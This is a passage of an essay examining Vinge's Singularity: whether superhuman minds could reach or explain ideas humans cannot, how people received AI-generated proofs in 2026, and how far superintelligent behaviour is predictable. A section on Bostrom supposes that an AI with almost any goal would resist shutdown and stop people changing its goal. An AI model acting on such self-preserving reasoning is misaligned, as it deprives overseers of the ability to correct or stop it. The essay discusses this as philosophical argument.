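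Sullivan's objection supports the charge that the threshold is undefined, because it has no clear answer until someone decides whether to count organisations on the human side of the comparison. Bostrom counted them, requiring a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every existing system, including today's companies and research communities. His requirement answers the objection but raises the standard well above the cleverest individual.

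If a system must outperform companies and laboratories to count as greater-than-human, the standard keeps rising, because companies keep improving and now use AI themselves. Comparing new systems with the companies and laboratories of 1993, when Vinge wrote his essay, would fix the standard, but a present-day company of ordinary people with good AI tools might then pass the test.

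## Could a superhuman mind reach ideas that humans could not?

Vinge expected superhuman minds to make progress that people would find harder to understand than any before it. If such minds only did sooner what people would have done anyway, crossing the threshold would matter much less. Whether they could do more depends on what "humans could not reach an idea" means, and it could mean at least four things.

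| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Not found in the time available | A proof that mathematicians would discover after another 500 years of work |
| Not conceivable by a human mind | A concept that no person could come up with, however long they tried |
| Not understandable even when explained | An idea that the best possible teacher could not get across to anyone |
| Not checkable | A true statement that people have no way to confirm |

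An idea can be out of reach in one of these ways but not the others. Most people could never have invented calculus, but millions learn it. Anyone can understand the statement that White can always force a win at chess, but checking it may take more steps than any computer will ever perform. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Others could check the result by running a program again, but that did not tell them why four colours are enough.

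A mind that surpassed people only in speed would have what Vinge calls weak superhumanity. To differ in kind, it would have to reach ideas that people could not conceive, or could not understand even with help.

### Goldfish and cognitive closure

Vinge compared people trying to understand superhumans with goldfish trying to understand people. A goldfish could not follow an election even with more time or a better teacher, just as speed alone would not help Vinge's fast-thinking dog. The comparison shows that minds can differ in kind, but not that there is another such difference above us.

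The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea more precise in a 1989 article, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. The property may still be real and natural. Monkeys, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron, but electrons exist and obey physical laws.

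McGinn argued that humans cannot understand whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People know their own consciousness through introspection, which doesn't show them brain cells, and they know the brain through observation, which doesn't show them experiences. Scientists do invent concepts for things they cannot observe, but McGinn thought they modelled these concepts on things they can observe. They would therefore never arrive at a concept that links brain cells to experience. A mind with different faculties might find the link obvious.

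The step about theoretical concepts is the weakest. Physicists describe the state of a particle as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, which is not much like anything they have observed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected to the comparison with animals, because monkeys cannot understand even the question of what electrons are, whereas people can ask in detail how the brain produces consciousness. McGinn might still be right, since a question can be easier to understand than its answer, but the comparison with monkeys gives his conclusion little support.

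Even if he is right about consciousness, an AI might have the same limit. People build AI systems and train them largely on human writing, so the systems could inherit gaps in human concepts. No example could settle the matter, because anyone who could describe an inconceivable idea would have conceived of it.

### Is human understanding general?

Robin Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison in 1998 because he thought it assumes that every creature is baffled by those far above it in intelligence. He thought the important difference was between minds that can think abstractly and minds that cannot. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and much more restricted ones. Hanson argued that humans became general when they acquired language. Goldfish, in his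 view, fail to understand people because they cannot handle abstract ideas, and the size of the gap matters little.

Hanson accepted that people might need new concepts to understand the most capable new minds, but he saw little reason to think nobody could explain those concepts to us. He gave the example of quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious work.

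He also wrote that some "really stupid" computer programs could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail. This example weakens his argument, because a program can store facts about elections and draw valid conclusions from them without any idea why people vote. If that counts as understanding, people can probably understand anything, but only in a sense too limited to settle the dispute.

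The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. Part of his argument relies on Alan Turing's finding that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same, so if a superhuman mind's thinking is a computation, a person could in principle carry it out too. The superhuman mind could have an advantage only in speed and memory, and people can use technology to increase their own. Deutsch also argues that believing in a part of the world that humans can never explain is no better than believing in the supernatural.

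But carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. Searle meant this as an objection to the idea that computers understand things, but it applies equally to a person who works through a superhuman mind's thoughts one step at a time. Deutsch could reply that people do more than follow rules, because they can create explanations of what they are doing. That may be true, but Turing's result does not prove it. The claim that people can explain everything is therefore a fairly optimistic conjecture about human creativity.

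### What memory and time rule out

Even if Deutsch is right, reproducing one second of a brain's work by hand would take hundreds of millions of years on Kurzweil's estimate. An idea that takes that long to follow is out of reach in practice, even if a person with unlimited time could follow it.

Memory is a less obvious limit. Psychologists estimate that people can keep only about four separate items in mind at once, but people get around this by combining items. A musician hears a chord instead of separate notes, and a mathematician uses the word "group" for a whole set of rules. People can therefore understand an idea with thousands of parts if someone can arrange the parts into a few larger ones that each make sense.

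An idea that could not be divided this way would be much harder to understand. If every part affected every other, ten parts would have 45 connections between them and a thousand parts would have 499,500. A person could write all of these down and check them one by one but would never see how they fit together. Nobody knows how many important ideas are like this. Science has done very well by looking for ideas that can be divided, perhaps because the world is mostly simple or because people find only the simple parts.

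Hanson answered that such limits apply only to individuals, because groups already understand things that none of their members does. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026) gives an example from his own research. The proof of the stability of black holes that he and others found fills well over two thousand pages in many papers. Klainerman can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof based on clearer concepts. A group can evidently produce and check a proof that its members still feel they do not understand well enough.

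Vinge replied that he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years, though it still went against his intuition. He now imagined a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but which had "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". Its unconscious parts would coordinate vast amounts of information and pass the results to the conscious part. People already work this way on a smaller scale, since much of their creativity is unconscious.

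Such a creature would be much easier to talk to than the goldfish comparison suggests. But people might still be unable to learn its best ideas, because it might not know how it had reached them. For instance, it could be right every time it predicted that a bridge would collapse but be unable to give a reason, so people could check its predictions without learning how to make them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

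Machines have been far better than people at chess for years. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and human players did not, and tried to teach them to people.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so a position can have more or less of it, as a place can be further north or south. To find these directions, they took positions in which AlphaZero rated one continuation clearly higher than another. They then searched for a simple direction along which positions in the higher-rated continuation lay further than those in the lower-rated one.

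The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's own games expressed it better than human games did and a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it. To test whether it could learn a concept, they trained the weaker version on example positions and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in other positions with the same concept.

In the last stage, four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones, although some improved much more than others.

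The study had only four players and no comparison group, so part of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. Still, people had played chess for centuries without making much use of these ideas, and the grandmasters apparently picked up some of them from examples. This is evidence that people can understand some ideas they have not found themselves.

It is weaker evidence that they could understand everything AlphaZero has learned. The researchers had already discarded any concept they could not teach to another machine, and the discarded ones may have been the strangest. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, so a club player might have learned nothing. Finally, finding the right move is easier than explaining why it is right.

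### How people have received AI proofs

When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026), in *After Math*, asked whether mathematics was about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess. Mathematics is a good test of what humans could not reach, because people had worked on many of the problems for decades and computers can check the solutions. In 1998, Vinge suggested that after the Singularity, people might be able to achieve any goal they could state and objectively measure, though he accepted that some clear goals would remain impossible. Proving a theorem is close to an ideal example of a goal that can be stated and measured objectively.

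On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts, which Li and colleagues describe as 372 families of related results. Many came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The company withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. More results followed in October and November.

How long a problem has been open turns out to be a poor guide to how hard its solution is to follow.

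| Problem | Open since | What people have done with the AI solution |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Checked it by computer, but not yet explained it |
| Unit distance problem | 1946 | Improved on it shortly afterwards |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | Begun to work through it, with AI help |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | about 2000 | Posted simpler proofs within days |
| Spanning trees in linear time | several decades ago | Verified and simplified it before publishing |

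The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the number grows hardly any faster than *n*. According to *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, GPT-5.5 Pro disproved this with a construction in which the number of pairs grows as *n* to the power 1 + ε, where ε is about 10⁻³⁸. People had failed to find a counterexample in eighty years, but the mathematician Will Sawin understood the model's idea well enough to soon raise the exponent to about 1.014.

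### Unique Games

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns optimisation problems such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. It implies that for many such problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean infeasible for large cases. OpenAI's October release included a proof with a Lean certificate.

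Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the proof that night. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published some of her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which she called "some alien craziness". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can detect errors. The new code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that researchers already had for such proofs.

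Her description is the best evidence among these results for an idea that people would not have conceived. But she also suspected that there might be a proof using a more natural code, and wrote that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", which suggests she did not think the code was beyond human understanding. The field was also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. People might well have reached the theorem eventually by another route.

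Aaronson wrote on 7 October, one day after the proofs' release, that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. But most specialists need much longer than a day to understand a major proof by another human.

### Algorithms that people had missed

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing yes or no for each of *n* variables so that every condition in a list of short conditions holds. The hypothesis stated that, in the worst cases, the number of steps any method needs to solve 3-SAT multiplies by some fixed factor with each added variable. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that this is false. Anthropic posted its own refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October with no human input.

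According to Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation*, researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They may have used AI, but simplifying a proof usually requires understanding it, so the simpler proofs are strong evidence against the idea that machine discoveries must be incomprehensible. People may not have found the algorithm earlier because computer scientists had based a large body of work on the hypothesis, and few had much reason to spend years looking for an algorithm they thought did not exist.

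A spanning tree is a set of links that connects every point in a network without any loops. Each link has a weight, and the problem is to find the tree with the smallest total weight. People had come close to the ideal method. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published one whose expected time grows in proportion to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. A few years later, Bernard Chazelle found a method that avoids random choices and is slower by a factor so small that it hardly matters in practice.

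In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed the gap with a method that uses no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of links. In their paper, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. People had not found the idea in the time available, but these three understood it well enough to improve its presentation. Since earlier researchers had come so close, it would be odd to call it inconceivable.

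Aaronson's post also covers Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the late 1970s that the permanent, a formula for combining the numbers in a square table, is much harder to compute than a similar formula called the determinant. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day, with different estimates of how much harder the permanent must be. This suggests that the companies' systems used at least partly different arguments, so people may have missed more than one way to prove the conjecture.

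Some results also changed experts' opinions about what was within reach. Multiplying two tables of *n* by *n* numbers in the obvious way takes about *n*³ steps, and researchers had spent over fifty years lowering the exponent. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October and proved in November that it can't go any lower. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled colleagues who were extremely confident that the lowest possible exponent was 2. He had never expected proving that it was above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Because people can be so wrong about how far away a result is, there is reason to distrust anyone who calls an idea permanently out of reach.

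### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and roughly one in ln *x* numbers near *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln *x* for every whole number from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 78,600 primes. The actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a million.

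Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, and on 20 November 2026 he released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean without a readable paper. Leo Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the one stated in the library, and several separately written programs accepted the proof.

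So people can check the result, at least if they trust the software. Aaronson points out that Lean has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, which is why checkers written by different people are useful. A person could not check the result by hand, because reading every line once would take about 600 days at one line a second for eight hours a day.

The length of an AI's proof may keep people from understanding it. Frank Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version is about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge had earlier said 250,000, but admitted that was a joke. At ten pages per working day, one reader would need about 24 years to finish it. But Alpöge also said he expected most of it to be unnecessary, so its present length is a poor guide to how long a good explanation would be.

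In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs, all announced on the same day, by how "digested" they were. The first, about the Euler equations for fluids, is written for people to read. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, has a clear overall strategy along lines experts had expected, but still needs a properly written version. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ranked last. Tao thought it would take some time to digest, though he noted that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge for help.

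Other mathematicians also describe the proof as something people have not yet understood. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that explaining and reconstructing the ideas will probably take years, "since human mathematicians move only at biological speeds". The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, looks forward to learning more "as we collectively come to understand it". Neither suggests that the proof contains an idea no human could grasp.

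There are good reasons for their confidence. Tao's first impression was that the argument used the full power of the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry, two large bodies of theory that people created. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, whereas OpenAI obtained most of its October results from a single prompt each. A proof built from human concepts, with a human choosing much of the direction, is weak evidence for ideas that humans could not conceive, but strong evidence of a result that they had not found in 167 years.

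A proof by a human would have been the clearest evidence that people could have managed without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a long draft of an attempted proof the same day, by Alessandro Masullo, that was "all human, with no AI". Within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil of problems they had found with the help of AI models. Nobody has shown that the draft can be repaired, so it does not yet settle the question.

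### Hard ideas or bad explanations?

A proof can be hard to follow because its ideas are difficult or because they are explained badly. Much of the trouble with OpenAI's release seems to be bad explanation. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper was "so horribly written" that she could not read it without AI help, and that it cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what a central part of the construction achieved, its answer combined claims from all over the paper, which contained the information but not in a useful order.

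Sophie Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known, and that OpenAI had not done this. Mathematicians have started to do some of this work themselves. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the manuscripts. The organizers would have little reason to try if they thought humans could not understand the contents.

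A good explanation can quickly make a proof understandable. In September, Tristan Buckmaster phoned Tao and explained the main ideas of a proof about fluid equations, written with considerable help from AI (Tao, 2026). Tao then summarised the method in a few sentences. It repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to an existing flow, and the larger movements of the flow amplify each new set of ripples until it dominates. The approach originally came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which must have made it easier to explain.

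A readable explanation can also differ from what a computer has checked. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution does not correspond to the written proof. Someone could fully understand the written proof and be wrong to think that the computer had confirmed it. The Lean proof could also be correct without anyone understanding why.

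Klainerman doubts that some machine proofs contain much to understand. If a machine succeeds only by checking a huge number of cases, its proof may establish a fact without revealing a principle behind it. He compares two results from the early nineteenth century. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and mathematicians have largely forgotten his original proof. Évariste Galois used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations can be solved with such a formula and why, and his theory changed algebra. On this view, the AI proofs of 2026 may resemble Abel's, and people or machines could still find a theory that explains them.

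Klainerman also argues that AI has yet to show that it can invent new concepts and theories, because it works best when people have already stated the question and developed the methods. The new code in the Unique Games proof is at least a partial counterexample, although it is a new mathematical object rather than a new field like the one that grew from Galois's work. If machines have not yet produced anything comparable to that field, we cannot learn from the results of 2026 whether people would be able to understand such work.

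Until recently, finding a proof was good evidence that a mathematician understood the subject. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" now that proofs can come without understanding. Shortly before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) worried that an AI solution might spoil a problem as a source of further advances. People often develop new methods while they struggle with a problem, and they may stop struggling once they know the answer. In October, Tao suggested in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) that people could instead use AI to explore the ideas around a result and understand them better.

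Even if people can understand any one of these proofs, they may not have time to understand them all. Klainerman warns that AI systems write papers much faster than mathematicians can check and understand them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty teams of specialists each needed six months to understand one family of results from OpenAI's October release. They would need nearly four years to finish all 372 families. If AI companies published a similar collection every year, the teams would fall further behind each year, and most of the new ideas would remain unknown because nobody had time to study them.

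## Can anything be predicted beyond the threshold?

People can predict what a mind will do without understanding its ideas, so the future after superhuman minds arrive might still be knowable even if those minds are incomprehensible. Vinge claimed that the minds would be incomprehensible and that the future would be unknowable, and he gave the second claim as his reason for the name "singularity".

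### The "opaque wall"

Vinge encountered the problem early in his career. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked directly to a computer. He never wrote the "important" sequel, about the first human with enhanced intelligence, but he once tried something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces Vinge's account, in which he concludes that extrapolation breaks down whenever writers consider intelligences greater than our own.

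By 1993, Vinge thought the whole genre was in trouble. Writers who tried to keep their technology plausible had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years ahead. He wrote that they now felt an "opaque wall across the future", because careful extrapolation reached the unknowable so soon. Even empires within the solar system now seemed to be beyond what they could predict.

In a later version of the essay, Vinge mentioned a "bag of tricks" that authors use to keep superhuman machines away from their plots. His own trick, in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, was to divide the galaxy into zones and allow superhuman minds only in the outer ones. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview with Vinge, describes many top science fiction writers as unwilling to speculate more than 20 years ahead.

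This is fairly weak evidence about forecasting, because a novel needs characters, conversations and particular events, while a forecast can be a single probability. An author who plays chess badly can easily write that a world champion wins without being able to invent the champion's moves.

But Vinge meant something stronger than ordinary surprise. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes him as saying that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, whereas a goldfish would remain "permanently clueless". A participant on the Extropians' mailing list made a similar distinction in July 1998. People in 1798 could not predict 1898, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of something like cryonics, the preservation of bodies for later revival. On this reading, Vinge worried that people would be "unable to imagine possibilities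 at all". That is hard to test in advance because nobody can list the possibilities they have failed to imagine.

### Why nobody can predict Deep Blue's moves

In its strong form, the Event Horizon school claims that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman mind would do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue.

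If a club player could always predict Deep Blue's next move, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move it would make in her position. She doesn't play that well, so she cannot always predict its moves.

The argument works against predicting every move exactly, but rougher predictions are often possible. If a program has only one legal way out of check, anyone can predict its move. Experts can also make sense of most moves by much stronger players. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, AlphaZero rarely makes a move that experts find incomprehensible. Experts can usually explain why its move is among the best candidates, though not always why it is better than the next best. Many of the exceptions make sense once an expert plays through a few continuations.

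The club player could also cheat by running a copy of the program. This doesn't refute the argument, because she would then have a player as good as Deep Blue helping her. But it shows that people can find out what a more intelligent machine would do if they can test a copy. Testing is much harder outside chess. To learn how an AI would act in a financial crisis, engineers would have to simulate the crisis closely enough for the copy to behave as the original would.

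### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky presented the strong claim as the view of a school other than his own, and he has since answered it. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the answer "In some respects, but not in every respect." Someone playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Similarly, the smarter an AI is, the harder its exact actions are to predict, and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal.

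In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. A commenter replied that this was not strange, since someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, because the thermostat responds to changes in the weather.

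LessWrong has a more precise version. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer with no idea which it will choose gives each a probability of 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, yet the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something the observer missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

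This convincingly answers the claim that people can know nothing about a smarter mind. But a chess program has a known goal, and the result also depends on the opponent and the starting position. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. The post puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, so a head start of four pawns would put a grandmaster rated 2,700 on roughly equal terms with it. To predict whether a superhuman AI would achieve its goals, people would similarly need to know what it started with, such as how much money and machinery it controlled.

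An article in Mind Matters (2019) also points out that people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". It adds that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. Nobody minds which pieces a chess program sacrifices on the way to winning, but people would have to live through the intermediate steps in the real world, so a forecast of the final result could leave out what they most wanted to know.

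### Bostrom on goals

In his 1998 commentary, Nick Bostrom called unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that people know little about the world after the Singularity and cannot find out more. He argued that people who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not anticipate the consequences of their actions. Spending an extra year testing a machine, for example, would be as likely to do harm as good.

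This does not prove the claim false, because people might have no way to steer. But it is a good objection to Vinge, who did not accept that people are powerless to steer. In 1993 he wrote that people had the freedom to "establish initial conditions" and make things happen in less harmful ways. In his 1998 replies, he called speculation about superhumans "a matter of life and death" if the transition were slow. Both statements assume that some knowledge of the future is possible.

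Bostrom also argued that people could use a superintelligence's values to predict what it would do. Its creators would choose those values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit them. Forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold when it was created and work out which world would best satisfy each. He called this the "track hypothesis" because once history had started on a track towards one of these worlds, it would continue to the end.

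Even on this hypothesis, many details would remain unknown. If a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure, people today could not say what arrangement of matter would achieve this or what the experiences would feel like. Other predictions depend less on knowing its values. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

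The weak point is the assumption that creators would get the values they intended. In 1998 Bostrom treated the alternative as a serious mistake and set it aside, but a forecaster has to consider how likely the mistake is. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was more careful and offered three ways to predict what a superintelligence would try to do:

- If its designers can reliably give it a goal, it will pursue that goal.
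- If engineers create it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although copying or enhancement could corrupt them.
- If nobody knows its goal, people can still ask what would help with almost any goal.

An AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay has a reason to keep itself running, because otherwise it could not finish the count, and a reason to stop people from changing its goal. Bostrom thought predictions based on such reasons would become more useful as machines became more intelligent, because the machines would be better at recognising those reasons. Not every philosopher agrees that the reasons apply so widely, since a mind with randomly chosen desires might want something that its own survival would not help bring about. Still, if Bostrom is even partly right, greater intelligence makes some behaviour easier to predict.

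### Limits on any mind

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, asked in his 1998 commentary what "unpredictable" means. People rarely predict anything with certainty. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving that outcome a very high probability. In Nielsen's view, people can make a prediction whenever they have reason to consider some futures more likely than others. Ruling out some futures is therefore enough. If five futures are equally likely, each has a probability of 20%, and ruling out two raises each of the other three to about 33%.

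Nielsen thought physics could rule out a good deal. Under special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, and physicists have strong reasons to think neither is possible. Light takes about three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars even when the planets are closest. People can therefore predict that no mind on Earth, however intelligent, will see an accident on Mars and respond to it there in less than six minutes.

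Existing theories may imply further limits that no one has noticed. In 1982 physicists discovered that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof used only facts known since the 1920s.

Nielsen's example from computer science needs a correction. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, the task is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit, given a short description of it. Nielsen wrote that a proof rules out an efficient solution on either an ordinary or a quantum computer. This is right for ordinary computers that make no random choices. Nobody had proved it for quantum computers, although most computer scientists would have expected it to be true.

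A harder problem would have supported his argument, such as one that provably requires memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Quantum computers cannot avoid this requirement, because an ordinary computer can simulate them with only modestly more memory, though it may take far longer.

The correction matters because a limit that rests on an unproved assumption can disappear, unlike a proved one. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and they lost that support when OpenAI's computer-checked proof refuted it in October 2026. Limits from physics are in between, because they rest on theories that experiments support but cannot prove. Vinge wrote in 1998 that some barriers people regard as immutable "may simply be misconceptions on our part".

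Proved limits on computation also rule out less than they appear to. Computer scientists have proved that the time needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board, but a program can beat every human without playing perfectly. A superhuman mind might similarly find a good enough answer to a problem it could not solve exactly.

Chaos limits what even a superhuman mind could predict. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow quickly. If errors in a forecast double every two days, extending the forecast by 20 days requires measurements about a thousand times more precise, and another 20 days requires a further thousandfold improvement. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes this as diminishing returns to intelligence. The statistics of chaotic motion often remain predictable, however. For example, nobody can predict whether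 it will rain in London on a given day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

Limits of this kind rule out some futures but don't show which of the others will happen. Nielsen himself was unsure whether people could say much about how politics and economies would develop after the threshold, because such forecasts often fail even for existing societies.

### What insects know about people

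Vinge's goldfish comparison suggests that people would be helpless. Hal Finney similarly compared people facing superhumans to insects facing people. Insects probably do not understand anything, so he asked instead whether their instincts predict human behaviour well enough for them to survive.

Animals can often predict simple aspects of human behaviour without understanding human thought. A butterfly flies away from any large animal, and this instinct works reasonably well on people, since some of them try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans without knowing anything about human society. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without coming close to understanding superhuman thought.

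He was right that prediction does not require understanding, but the example is less reassuring than it seems. The instinct to flee does not help a butterfly when a farmer ploughs up its meadow, and many insects have died out because people changed the land for reasons unrelated to insects. Insects also acquired their instincts over a huge number of generations, as those with worse instincts died. People would have much less time to learn about superhuman minds by trial and error.

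### A horizon that moves

Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity", because a horizon depends on who is looking. A person standing on a beach can see about 5 kilometres, while someone on a cliff 100 metres high can see about 36. Chislenko thought people would similarly differ in how far ahead they could see into the future, and that research organisations might understand and predict the world better than any of their predecessors.

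Michael Lorrey wrote that the internet society of 1998 must already seem superhumanly incomprehensible to some people, though its members thought of themselves as merely human. He therefore thought the Singularity would always be in the future. He expected groups with very different levels of technology to live in the same country without understanding one another, and compared this to an extreme generation gap.

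Vinge granted that "horizon" has the advantage of implying that change continues. He still preferred "singularity", partly because "horizon" reminded him of earlier technological changes, which flexible human minds could absorb.

Vinge also thought "horizon" implied that the same person would be there before and after the change. He thought a child differed too much from an embryo for the metaphor to fit, even if someone could describe the child as an enhanced embryo. He also had in mind computer networks, where processes constantly form, merge and disappear. If some of those processes were as intelligent as people, it would be hard to say who had crossed the horizon.

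Both of these reasons to expect a very large change hold whether or not anyone can predict it. Parents cannot foresee everything about the child an embryo will become, but they can safely predict that it will learn to walk and talk.

### A definition or a consequence?

In 1998 Vinge gave up the literal claim that everything after the Singularity is unknowable. On 7 September Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him, although Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson found it hard to object to the replacement phrase, "qualitatively less understandable".

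Hanson thought the remaining disagreement was about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that if our descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years, the result would be very hard to imagine today. Vinge's radical claim was that a comparable change might take only a few years after superhuman AI arrived. This makes the wall less mysterious. People would be unable to see past it because so much would change so quickly, even if no single step was beyond human understanding.

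Vinge kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable. In a later talk, which Brand summarises for the Long Now Foundation in *Vernor Vinge*, he still expected a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable". But he had never stopped describing the other side. In a 1996 piece, which he attached to his replies, he imagined a worldwide network of superhuman minds that merge for large problems and split up for small ones. He expected competition among them to be less deadly than in nature, with the losers contributing what they knew, as bacteria do when they exchange genes. This description may be wrong, but it is more than anyone could say about a completely unknowable future.

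Unpredictability works better as a possible consequence of the Singularity than as part of its definition. If it were part of the definition, whether a Singularity had happened would depend on who was asked, because some people can foresee more than others. If superhuman minds transformed the world in 2035 and somebody had correctly described the result in advance, there would have been no Singularity. Even Vinge's prediction that progress would speed up would count against a Singularity if it came true.

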